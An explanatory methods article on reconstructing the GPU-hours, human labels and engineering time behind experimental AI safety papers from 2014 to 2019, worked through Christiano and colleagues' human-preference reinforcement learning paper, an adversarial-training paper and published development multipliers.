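# Estimating the GPU-hours and labor behind AI safety papers of 2014–2019

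## What is being estimated, and for which papers

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, or at least fail less harmfully. In the experimental part of this work, researchers train a model, change something about the training, and measure how the model behaves afterwards. A "safety paper" here means any paper with experiments that its authors or the field present as AI safety research. Few safety papers published between 2014 and 2019 report the GPU-hours and labor their experiments took.

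Estimating the GPU-hours and labor behind an experiment helps show whether a small group, such as a few graduate students with a modest grant, could have done it, and why nobody did it sooner or did ten more like it. If the experiment needed a large company's cluster, limited access to hardware may well be the reason. If it needed one rented machine for a week, the reason was probably a shortage of people with the right skills or of people who thought the question worth their time. The estimate can be fairly rough, since an error of a factor of two rarely changes the conclusion, though an error of a factor of a hundred usually does.

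### Runs, GPU-hours and FLOP

The basic unit of experimental work is the training run, which is one model trained once with one group of settings. A neural network starts from random numbers, and in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to raise a score, the reward) the agent's early actions are largely random too. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds can give very different results, so researchers often repeat a run with several seeds and plot the average. One line in a figure may therefore represent three or five runs.

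Most training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) notes that AlexNet, the image classifier that won a major contest in 2012, trained on 2 GPUs for 5 to 6 days, which is 240 to 288 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour figure means little without the GPU model, since newer models do far more in an hour.

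GPU-hours are also easy to miscount when runs share a processor. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports ten overlapping runs whose durations add up to 105.33 hours, although the whole batch finished within 11.19 hours. If all ten shared one GPU, as the paper assumes for its estimate, they used about 11 GPU-hours, and the summed durations would be more than nine times too high.

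A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. This gives a way to compare different processors. Thompson and colleagues use a quantity they call hardware burden:

$$\text{hardware burden} = \text{number of processors} \times \text{FLOP/s of each} \times \text{time}$$

The Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, for instance, has an advertised speed of 10,609 billion FLOP/s, or about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per hour. Real training reaches only a fraction of the advertised speed, called the utilization.

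The three inputs to estimate are computation, human labels, and research and engineering time. Human labels are judgments that people supply as training data. Research and engineering time is measured in engineer-months (one month of full-time work by one person). A paper can require little of one input and a lot of another, so GPU-hours alone don't show whether a small group could have done the work.

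### The running example

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which uses all three inputs and so serves well as a worked case. Their aim was to train an agent on a task for which nobody has written down a reward. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to judge. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to assign a reward $\hat r$ to what the agent observes ($o$) and does ($a$) at each step. It does so by fitting the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

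$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The agent meanwhile trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward and keeps producing new clips for the person to compare. By default, the method trains three predictors, averages them, and sends the person the pairs for which the three predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with contractors judging the clips. As baselines, they used a synthetic judge that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also taught three behaviors that had no existing reward function: a one-legged robot doing backflips, a two-legged robot running on one leg, and a car in the game Enduro keeping level with the traffic.

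### Boundary, purpose and sample

An estimate for the same study can be 15 GPU-hours or 280, depending on which runs the estimator counts. For *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026), a medical paper with unusually good records, a single training run took 12.7 to 16.9 GPU-hours on Nvidia A6000 processors, and the three replicated runs together took 44.8. The cluster's job accounting, which also included pilots and check runs, recorded 279.6 A6000 GPU-hours up to a cutoff date, plus smaller amounts on other processors. One set of early pilots used 48.4 GPU-hours, more than the three replicated runs combined.

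So an estimate has to name its boundary. It can cover one run. It can cover every run whose results appear in the paper, the published-run total. Or it can cover the project total, which adds debugging, tuning and abandoned experiments. A careful reader can often work out the published-run total from the paper alone. The project total takes either the authors' logs or a multiplier borrowed from projects that kept logs. For the question of whether a small group could have done the work, the project total is the better guide, because a group attempting something new pays for its failures too. (A group that repeats a known method can skip some of them.)

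The estimate also depends on its purpose, because what the work cost its authors may be quite different from what an outsider would have paid. A laboratory that owns its machines pays for wear and electricity, while an outsider pays to rent them. Christiano and colleagues used roughly the outsider's price in a footnote, pricing one Atari run at the monthly rate of a Google cloud machine and the contractors' time at the US minimum wage. For the three new behaviors, though, they gave the feedback themselves. That labor would not appear on an invoice, but an outsider would still have had to find someone to watch the clips. If the question is access, the estimate should use the outsider's price on the date of the experiments.

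That leaves the choice of papers. In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released the nearest thing to a complete list of the field's output. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society.) They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with a safety focus, which gave about 360 items, and added about 570 more with patchier coverage. This makes a usable sampling frame, but it needs some repair before it fits the experimental papers of 2014 to 2019:

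- Coverage of 2015 and earlier is incomplete, so papers from the first two years need a separate search.
- "Technical safety" in the database includes decision theory and other work without experiments, which the estimator has to remove by hand.
- Riedel and Deibel leave out papers that people would likely have written without any concern about transformative AI. Much of the work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) drops out for this reason, although some readers would call it safety research.
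- For 2019 the database has 73 formal technical papers from the safety organizations and 92 from everyone. At least a fifth therefore came from outside, and since the search there was less thorough, the real share is probably higher.

Riedel and Deibel date a published article by its publication, even if a preprint had circulated for years. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, appears under 2020. An experimental paper with a similar history would be matched to the wrong year's hardware prices or fall outside 2014–2019.

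Famous papers would be easier to work from because they are the best documented, but they would make a poor sample. Riedel and Deibel warn that the top of their citation rankings depends heavily on what counts as a safety paper, since borderline papers have wider audiences and can dominate the counts. A similar sampling problem affected estimates of how fast training compute grew. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) report in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems and found a doubling time of about 6 months for the same era of deep learning. They attribute the difference to the earlier analysis's small sample and its assumption of a single trend, when a separate group of very large models had appeared around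 2015 and 2016.

Their counts show how much the selection can matter. From 2016 to 2022 they have 60 regular-scale systems and 19 large-scale ones, which are roughly a hundred times larger. Suppose, for simplicity, that every regular system costs 1 unit and every large one costs 100. The median system then costs 1 unit, the average over all 79 is about 25, and a list of only the large systems would put the typical cost at 100. These three figures from the same data would lead to very different conclusions about whether money held researchers back. Even the full set of 123 consists of "milestone" systems, so it is itself a list of well-known work.

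A bibliography does not remove every bias of this sort. It lists only experiments that somebody finished and wrote up, so it also omits those that were too expensive to carry out.

### Why reconstruction is necessary

Ideally, an estimator would copy the figure from the paper. Thompson and colleagues tried something close to this with 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, translation and other standard tasks, but many of the papers contained too little information to work out the computation. Their counts by benchmark add up to 609 models. They had the number of operations needed for a single pass through the network for 126 of these (21%), the hardware burden for 137 (22%), and complete data for 62 (10%).

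The gap was widest for small experiments. Of the 157 models they counted on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of tiny images, six came with the computation per pass and none with the hardware burden. These models came from ordinary deep learning papers, and safety papers may have reported more or less. But if authors left the figures out because they thought a small experiment's compute wasn't worth reporting, small safety experiments probably have the same gap.

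Conferences have since asked for more detail. Thompson and colleagues mention early reproducibility checklists at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, but found few papers outside image classification with enough detail on computation per pass. The 2025 NeurIPS author FAQ links to a 2021 blog post on how the organizers created the present checklist, so that checklist came after the 2014–2019 papers. In its compute item, the organizers ask authors for the type of hardware, the compute for each run and the total, and whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. They reject papers that lack the checklist without reading them, but answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the checklist preamble in *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept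 learning* (2025).

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is an example of detailed compute reporting. It reports about 907 GPU-hours for training 54 language models on a number puzzle, with one Nvidia A100 per run, and 324 for evaluation. It also gives separate figures for the smaller experiments in its appendices. Each training run took 2.7 to 4.6 hours for small models, 8.2 to 21.9 for medium and 18.3 to 58.7 for large. With 18 models of each size, the training total must be between roughly 530 and 1,530 GPU-hours, which is consistent with the reported 907. Hardly any paper from 2017 gives enough detail for this check. The 2026 paper doesn't mention preliminary or failed runs, so its figures give a total for the published runs but not for the whole project.

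Some answers give much less detail than others, as two recent alignment papers show. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 153 GPU-hours, broken down by type of experiment, while *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) answers "Yes" and adds only a sentence asserting that the information is sufficient.

Broader surveys suggest that sparse reporting is closer to the norm. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, of which 16.51% give the number of GPUs and 24.22% the type. It also surveyed authors, who could supply GPU-hours for 281 papers, but 88.6% of those papers had not reported the figure. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) manually audited 240 language-processing papers that mention GPUs, and concluded that GPU-hours generally cannot be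 calculated from their details without added assumptions. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, a notice for an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, argues for a consistent reporting norm, partly because it would help separate progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms. For a paper from 2017, the estimator still has to assemble the information piece by piece.

### The record for each paper

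Before any calculation, it helps to write down what a paper actually reports. The table does this for the running example.

| Entry | What to write down | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions read | Preprint or proceedings, date, appendices | Preprint with two appendices | Known |
| Hardware | Processor model and number for each experiment | 16 CPUs and one Nvidia K80 GPU, for Atari | Reported for Atari, assumed for robotics |
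| Steps | Length of each run, with its unit | 50 million timesteps for Atari; no number in the text for robotics | Reported for Atari, otherwise from the plots |
| Seeds | Runs behind each curve | An appendix remark that one curve averages 2 runs "rather than 3" | Partly reported; check the figure captions |
| Conditions | Every setting with its own result | Human, synthetic and true-reward training on 15 tasks; six ablations, one for robotics only; three new behaviors | Reported |
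| Labels | Number for each task, and who gave them | 700 human queries per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game, 800 to about 1,300 per new behavior | Reported |
| Authors | Names, affiliations, roles, acknowledgments | Acknowledgments name four contractors and mention others; no time per person | Time assumed |
| Code | Repository, libraries, algorithms | TensorFlow and OpenAI Gym; the text mentions no code release | Partly reported |

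(An ablation is a run with one part of the method removed or changed, to see how much that part matters.)

The status column needs as much care as the numbers, because an assumed entry needs a range and a reported one usually does not. Reported entries can still mislead. Christiano and colleagues write that the learning rate in their Atari runs falls to zero after 80 million timesteps, and add in parentheses that the runs stopped at 50 million. Copying the first number would overstate the training by 60%. The agent also acts only once every four game frames, so confusing frames with timesteps can cause an error of a factor of four. The text on the Atari results lists synthetic conditions of 350, 700 and 1,400 queries, but discusses a result with 3,300 synthetic labels a few lines later. The first list matches the robotics experiments and is probably left over from that section. It is safest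 to take the Atari conditions from the figure and note the discrepancy with the text in the record.

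## Estimating GPU-hours for the published experiments

The published-run total is the number of runs multiplied by the GPU-hours per run. Finding the number of runs is mostly counting. Estimating the hours per run takes more arithmetic, and the method depends on the kind of experiment.

### Three ways to find the hours for one run

An estimator can start from the authors' own statement, from a measured speed, or from a count of operations. In order of preference:

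1. Stated hours. The authors say how many GPUs they used and for how long.

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \text{GPUs} \times \text{hours}$$

2. Measured throughput. The authors give the number of training steps, and someone has timed the same code on the same hardware.

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \text{GPUs} \times \frac{\text{steps}}{3600 \times \text{steps per second}}$$

3. Operation count. The authors describe the network and the amount of training, and the estimator works out the FLOP.

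$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{3600 \times \text{peak FLOP/s of one GPU} \times \text{utilization}}$$

The estimator uses stated hours first because they already include everything that slowed the run down, such as a GPU waiting for data, and don't require any knowledge of the network. A measured throughput includes the same delays if it was measured on a similar setup. An operation count includes none of them, so the estimator has to guess their combined effect when setting the utilization.

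Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, instead favors counting operations where possible, because Epoch wants to know the FLOP. For instance, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days for an image model, iGPT-L. Epoch had to assume a number format and 30% utilization to convert this to FLOP, whereas converting it to GPU-hours only requires multiplying by 24, which gives about 60,000.

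The simplest way to measure throughput is to run the released code for a few minutes on the right GPU. If no code was released, the logs of a later reproduction may be enough. In reinforcement learning, the CPUs, the simulator and the number of game copies running in parallel also have to match the original setup. The exact algorithm matters too. Christiano and colleagues sometimes write "A3C" in their results section, but they state in their appendix that they used A2C, a version in which all the copies wait for each other before the network updates. A speed measured for ordinary A3C, in which the copies don't wait, could be quite different.

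### Counting operations

In a forward pass, a network turns an input into an output. In a backward pass, the software works out how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much: for each layer, the software computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, and each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Training on one example therefore costs about three forward passes:

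$$\text{training FLOP} = 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The factor of three is a heuristic. The first layer, for example, has nothing before it that needs a gradient, so training it takes as much compute as two of its forward passes instead of three.

A forward pass takes about two operations per connection, one multiplication and one addition. For a fully connected layer from $N$ units to $M$ units, that is $2NM$. A convolutional layer slides $D$ small filters, each $K \times K$ pixels and $C$ channels deep, over an image. If its output is $H'$ by $W'$ pixels, it takes

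$$2 \times K^2 \times C \times D \times H' \times W'$$

Some authors and software tools report multiply-adds, which count each multiplication and addition together as one operation, so the estimator has to double their figure. The layer table in Epoch AI's current documentation also contains an error. It gives $2H^2W^2CD/S^2$ for a convolutional layer with stride $S$ (the number of pixels the filter moves at a time), which leaves out the filter size and squares the image size. For the first layer of a standard Atari network, this formula gives about 800 million FLOP instead of the correct 6.6 million. Epoch AI's older guide has the right formula in its table but makes the same error in a worked example.

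The peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's specifications, which list a separate peak for each number format. According to Epoch AI, models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, so the 32-bit peak is a sensible default. If a paper doesn't name its GPU, Epoch AI suggests using the average peak of the hardware in that year's papers, which was $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s in 2014 and $9.37 \times 10^{12}$ in 2018. The 2019 average, $6.79 \times 10^{13}$, is about seven times the 2018 figure. It would be a poor guess for a small safety project because it is far above what an ordinary GPU could do at the time.

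Epoch AI recommends assuming a utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. These values are rough. In Epoch's own tests of convolutional networks on single GPUs, utilization ranged from 30% to 75%, while OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* typically assumes 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a short summary of the Epoch method, that they are uncertain which rate is best. Academic projects may well fall toward the low end. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most did not actively try to optimize their training ("I press the train button and wait").

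### One Atari run

For the running example, the estimator can use stated hours, since Christiano and colleagues write in their cost footnote that Atari training on the 16-CPU, one-K80 machine took about a day. One run therefore cost about 24 K80-hours. With 50 million timesteps per run, the throughput was

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps}}{24 \times 3600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 580 \text{ steps per second}$$

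Sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel, so each copy ran about 36 steps per second. At four game frames per step, that is about 145 frames per second, or a little over twice the game's normal speed.

An operation count gives a very different answer. The agent uses the Atari network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. It takes in four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels and has three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units. These four layers take about 6.6, 5.3, 3.6 and 3.2 million FLOP, or 18.7 million for a forward pass. At every timestep the agent runs one forward pass to choose its action, and it later trains on that timestep at the cost of three more:

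$$4 \times (1.87 \times 10^7) \times (5 \times 10^7) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}$$

Converting this to hours requires the peak speed of "one Nvidia K80 GPU", which could mean a whole K80 board or one of the processors on it. *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning* (Barrus, 2017) describes eight GPUs as four K80 boards, so each board holds two processors. Google rented out the processors separately, for at least $0.70 an hour according to ServeTheHome's *Google Cloud Platform with new NVIDIA GPU Support*. At that rate a full board would have cost about $1,020 a month, but Christiano and colleagues give roughly $700 for the whole machine, so they almost certainly mean one processor. Using the full board's peak speed would give half the correct number of hours.

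The K80 came out in 2014, so Epoch AI's 2014 average of $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s is a reasonable stand-in for one of its processors. At 40% utilization, the run should then have taken

$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{15}}{3.35 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ seconds}$$

This is about 47 minutes, and the authors report a day. The count is too low by a factor of about 30.

Part of the gap comes from the reward predictors, which the count has left out so far. From the layer sizes in the appendix, one predictor needs about 6.5 million FLOP for a forward pass. Christiano and colleagues write that on their hardware the predictor typically processed one label for every ten timesteps. That makes 5 million labels over a run, since the predictor loops over the same few thousand labels again and again. Each label involves two clips of 25 timesteps. If all three predictors trained at this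 rate, and each timestep cost three forward passes, the predictors needed

$$(5 \times 10^6) \times 50 \times 3 \times 3 \times (6.5 \times 10^6) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about four times the compute used for the agent itself. The predictors also score every step the agent takes, which adds another $10^{15}$ FLOP. The total is about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, which would take four hours at 40% utilization. So even with the predictors included, the estimated compute accounts for only a sixth of the day.

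The K80 probably spent most of the remaining time waiting. In each round of training, the network chooses an action for each of the 16 games, the CPUs play the games forward and shrink the new images, and the network can't choose again until it has those images. After five rounds, the network trains on the 80 timesteps it has collected. A run has about 3.1 million rounds, so at one run per day each round took about 28 milliseconds. The K80 needed less than 1 millisecond of that for the agent's network and about 4 for the predictors, again at 40% utilization.

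Christiano and colleagues don't say where the other 23 milliseconds went, but the most likely explanation is the simulator and the image processing on the CPUs, together with the overhead of sending many tiny batches to a GPU. The implied utilization over the whole day is about 7%, or just over 1% for the agent's network alone. The formula would give the right answer with 7%, but nobody could have known to use that figure without the reported run time of one day.

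The same problem should come up for any agent of this period that had a small network and a simulator that ran on CPUs. For such papers, an operation count gives at best a lower bound, so a throughput figure is a better basis for the estimate. A K80-hour in this paper is effectively an hour on a 16-CPU machine with a K80 in it. A faster GPU would have shortened these runs only a little, while more CPUs might have shortened them a lot.

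### A case where counting works

Operation counts predict GPU-hours much more accurately for ordinary supervised training, where the network is large and the next batch of data is already in memory. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, they altered each training image with an attack before the network trained on it. The attack starts from a random point near the image and takes seven steps, each moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, within a fixed limit.

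The larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks has three groups of five residual units (blocks that add their input back to their output), with two convolutions per unit. The groups have 160, 320 and 640 filters and work on images 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide. A typical convolution in the first group takes

$$2 \times 3^2 \times 160 \times 160 \times 32 \times 32 \approx 4.7 \times 10^8 \text{ FLOP}$$

In the later groups, the number of filters doubles whenever the image width halves, so a typical convolution takes the same number of FLOP in every group. The network has 27 such convolutions, and the remaining layers add about 4%. A forward pass therefore takes about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, roughly 700 times as many as for the Atari network.

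Every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu et al., 2019) estimates that training with $K$ attack steps takes roughly $K + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. For seven steps, that is 8 times as much, or the equivalent of 24 forward passes per image. This may be slightly too high. An attack step changes the image, not the weights, so the software can skip the weight gradients, which reduces the step's computation from the equivalent of three forward passes to two. Seven such steps plus one training step are equivalent to 17 forward passes.

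Shafahi and colleagues' training times can be used to check this. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, ordinary training took 811 minutes. Training with two attack steps took 2,053 minutes, and with seven it took 5,157. Each attack step added about 621 minutes in both cases, or 77% of the ordinary training time. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven steps took 5,418, so each step added 85%. Based on the count, each step should add 67% if the software skips the weight gradients and 100% if it computes them. Both measurements are between those figures.

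To get hours, the estimator also needs the length of training. The configuration file in the released code, Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *cifar10 challenge* (2017), has entries for the number of training steps, the batch size and the number of attack steps. The usual setting for this method is 200 epochs of 50,000 images, or 10 million images. A run takes about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP with 17 forward passes per image, or about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ with 24.

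Shafahi and colleagues write that this training takes about four days on a Titan X. Nvidia sold two cards under that name, one from 2015 and a much faster one from 2016. The 2016 card is about as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti, which is advertised at $1.06 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. At that speed and 40% utilization, the count predicts 147 hours with 17 passes and 208 hours with 24. Their table lists 5,418 minutes, or 90 hours, so the count is too high by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, which is close enough for most purposes.

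The measured time also helps identify the number of passes and the card. With 17 passes, the 2016 card would have run at about 65% utilization, which is within the range Epoch AI measured on single GPUs. With 24 passes, it would have run at 92%, and Epoch considers anything over 75% very unlikely. Even with 17 passes, the 2015 card would have needed to run at about its full advertised speed or faster, so the timing probably comes from the 2016 card. This argument is not conclusive, because low-level optimizations can reduce the number of operations the hardware actually performs.

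Once such a timing exists, the estimator doesn't need to count operations for similar papers. Ninety hours for 10 million images is about 31 images per second, compared with about 214 for ordinary training. For another paper with the same network, attack and card, the estimator can divide the number of training images by 31 to get the training time in seconds.

### Counting the runs

The number of runs in an experiment is

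$$\text{runs} = \text{tasks} \times \text{conditions} \times \text{seeds}$$

and the estimator adds up the experiments. Tasks and conditions are usually in the text, but the number of seeds is often only in a figure caption.

According to the caption for the main Atari results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, each curve is an average of three runs, except for real human feedback, which is a single run. Each of the seven games has one human-feedback condition, one true-reward condition and several synthetic conditions with different numbers of labels. The three label counts in the text probably belong to the robotics experiments, but three synthetic conditions per game is still the best reading. One more or one fewer per game would change the total by 21 runs, or about 500 GPU-hours.

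Five of the six ablations apply to Atari, again with three runs per curve according to their caption. Across seven games that would be 105 runs, but one curve has only two runs, so the total is 104.

| Atari experiment | Games × conditions × seeds | Runs | K80-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 7 × 1 × 1 | 7 | 168 |
| Synthetic labels | 7 × 3 × 3 | 63 | 1,512 |
| True reward | 7 × 1 × 3 | 21 | 504 |
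| Ablations | 7 × 5 × 3, less one | 104 | 2,496 |
| New behavior in Enduro | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | about 2 |
| Total | | 196 | about 4,700 |

All rows except Enduro use 24 hours per run, a figure that is less certain for some rows than for others. For example, agents that learn from the true reward don't need a reward predictor, so they may have finished sooner. If they took half a day each, the total would fall by about 250 hours, or 5%. If the ablation results include new runs of the unmodified method instead of reusing the main results, the total would rise by 21 runs. Both effects are small, and the rounding in "about a day" could easily matter more.

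More than half of the GPU-hours went into ablations, and less than 4% into the runs with human feedback, which are the main point of the paper. The whole set would have taken more than six months on one machine, or about ten days on twenty. A group that only wanted to see whether human feedback could teach an agent to play one Atari game needed one machine for one day, assuming the method worked the first time.

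### What the misreadings would do to the total

The record for this paper already flags several numbers that are easy to misread. The effect of a misreading depends on the estimation method. A wrong step count doesn't affect an estimate based on stated hours, but it can greatly change one based on measured throughput. At 580 steps per second, treating the learning-rate schedule's 80 million timesteps as the run length would raise the estimate from 24 to 38 hours per run, and the total for the 195 full-length runs from about 4,700 to about 7,500 GPU-hours.

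Confusing timesteps with game frames is worse because it can make the estimate too low or too high. An estimator who mistakes the 50 million timesteps for frames will divide by four and get 6 hours per run, or about 1,200 in total. One who correctly converts them into 200 million frames, but then divides by a speed in steps per second, will get 96 hours per run and almost 19,000 in total, 16 times as much.

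Christiano and colleagues write that the new behavior in Enduro took roughly 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of interaction, but "frames" could mean timesteps or game frames. The run took about 1.9 hours at the usual speed if they meant timesteps, or about half an hour if they meant game frames. People needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average query, so 1,300 queries would have taken between 65 and 110 minutes. That fits within 1.9 hours but not within half an hour, so the table uses timesteps as the more plausible reading.

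Copying the wrong label counts for Atari doesn't change the GPU-hour estimate as long as the number of conditions is right. The predictor keeps training on whatever labels it has for as long as the agent trains, so a run with 1,400 labels should take about as long as one with 5,500. The wrong counts would change an estimate of human labor.

### The robotics runs

The robotics experiments have more runs than the Atari ones. According to the captions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, each curve averages five runs, except that human feedback again has a single run. Each of the eight tasks therefore has one run with human feedback, five for each of three synthetic label counts, and five with the true reward, so the main results take $8 \times (1 + 3 \times 5 + 5) = 168$ runs. Six ablations add 240 if they cover all eight tasks, and the two new robot behaviors bring the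 total to 410.

The paper names a GPU only for the Atari experiments, and the robotics runs would have gained little from one. Their physics simulator ran on CPUs, and their reward predictor has only two layers of 64 units. With about 20 inputs, a forward pass through it takes around 11,000 FLOP, compared with 6.5 million for the Atari predictor. It is therefore reasonable to treat the robotics runs as CPU work and leave them out of the GPU-hours.

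If this is wrong, the error is probably small. The paper reports that each of the two new robot behaviors took under an hour to train. It doesn't give a time for the other robotics runs, but if all 410 took about an hour on the same kind of machine as the Atari runs, they would add about 410 K80-hours, or 9% of the Atari total.

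## Adding unpublished runs and pricing the total

The 4,700 K80-hours estimated for Atari cover only the runs behind published results. Christiano and colleagues briefly mention a few others. Early experiments led them to change the basic method in several ways, such as using more than one reward predictor and assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. They also tried different clip lengths and adjusted one setting of the robotics algorithm. They don't say how many runs any of this took or mention runs ruined by bugs, which papers rarely report.

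To get the project total, an estimator has to multiply the published-run total by a development multiplier from a project that kept records. Estimates from such projects range from 1.2 to 2,000 times the compute of one full training run, largely because teams differ in how many times they can afford to repeat a full run.

### Where the extra runs come from

One of the most useful records is Rahtz's (2018) *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, which describes rebuilding the running example's method as a side project. For a couple of months his training runs failed because of a mistake in how he normalized the rewards and pixel values. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine the whole time, so he had little reason to suspect that part of the code. He also missed a multithreading bug for several months because its only symptom was a small, slow drop in frames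 per second.

Researchers need extra runs even after the code is correct. Near the end of the project, Rahtz had trouble with his simplest task, moving a dot to the center of a square. He launched three more copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded. The sample was tiny, but it was enough to show that his earlier success had been partly luck. A researcher facing this much variation has to test every new idea with several seeds. In the running example, testing one idea on one Atari game with three seeds takes 72 K80-hours.

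Two people working on the same paper could also end up with quite different multipliers because their work habits differ. At first Rahtz started a new run for each guess about what was wrong, even though a run could take ten hours. He got more done once he spent longer thinking and ran fewer experiments.

### What the measured multipliers divide by

The largest ratio comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2020) examined the logs of every training job behind a 2018 model that performs four related language-processing tasks. The project took 4,789 jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours, or about 60 GPUs running for six months. That is 2,000 times the 120 GPU-hours needed to train the model once, and 83 times the 2,880 GPU-hours (24 jobs) that Strubell and colleagues estimate for tuning it for a new dataset. The jobs averaged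 only 50 GPU-hours, so many must have been smaller or stopped early.

At the other end, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that developing a large language model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. They had several pieces of evidence for this:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much compute as the main model, which gives a multiplier of at least 1.14.
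- The final run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used about 37% of the project's energy, which gives 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure has one unit of experimentation for every two of training, or 1.5, although "training" there includes some additional tuning and retraining.

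The upper limit of 4 is a judgment. Cottier and colleagues thought a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

The 2026 chest radiograph study described earlier falls in between. It used 279.6 GPU-hours on its main type of processor, about 6 times the total for its three replicated runs, or 19 times their average.

Rahtz lists 442 GPU-hours, plus CPU time of 7,700 core-hours on Google Compute Engine and 1,500 hours on his university's cluster. The cluster figure is elapsed time on jobs that used 4 to 16 cores, so it equals between 6,000 and 24,000 core-hours. That brings the CPU total to between 13,700 and 31,700 core-hours. Training an agent to play Pong took him 10 hours with 16 workers, or 160 core-hours, so the project's CPU time was enough for roughly 90 to 200 such runs.

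In the table, each project is divided by the same thing, one full training run.

| Project | One full run | Project total, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models, Cottier and colleagues | The final training run | 1.2 to 4 |
| Chest radiograph study | About 15 GPU-hours | 19 |
| Reproduction of the running example, Rahtz | 160 core-hours (Pong) | 90 to 200, without the GPU-hours |
| Four-task language-processing model of 2018, Strubell and colleagues | 120 GPU-hours | 2,000 |

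Records of this kind don't always lead to a multiplier. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar, 2021) uses 20 months of logs from a university cluster, which recorded GPU use every ten minutes and covered almost all the experiments for Kocmi's 2019 doctoral thesis. It converts the hours into energy, at 270 watts for most cards and 216 for one type, including air conditioning, and then into 9.80 tonnes of CO2. An estimator who assumes that a kilowatt-hour of Czech electricity produced about 0.5 kg of CO2 can work back to about 20,000 kilowatt-hours, or 70,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours. That is equivalent to five or six GPUs running day and night for 20 months. But a thesis covers many experiments and has no single final run to divide by, so the logs are more useful as a measure of how much computing one doctoral student with a good cluster could use.

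### Why the ratio from large language models doesn't carry over

A team that trains a large language model can afford the full-size run only once or twice, so it does most of its experiments on much smaller models, and the final run almost necessarily dominates the total. No one could have repeated GPT-3's training run 2,000 times, but researchers can and do repeat a $25 run a few hundred times, although doing so is expensive.

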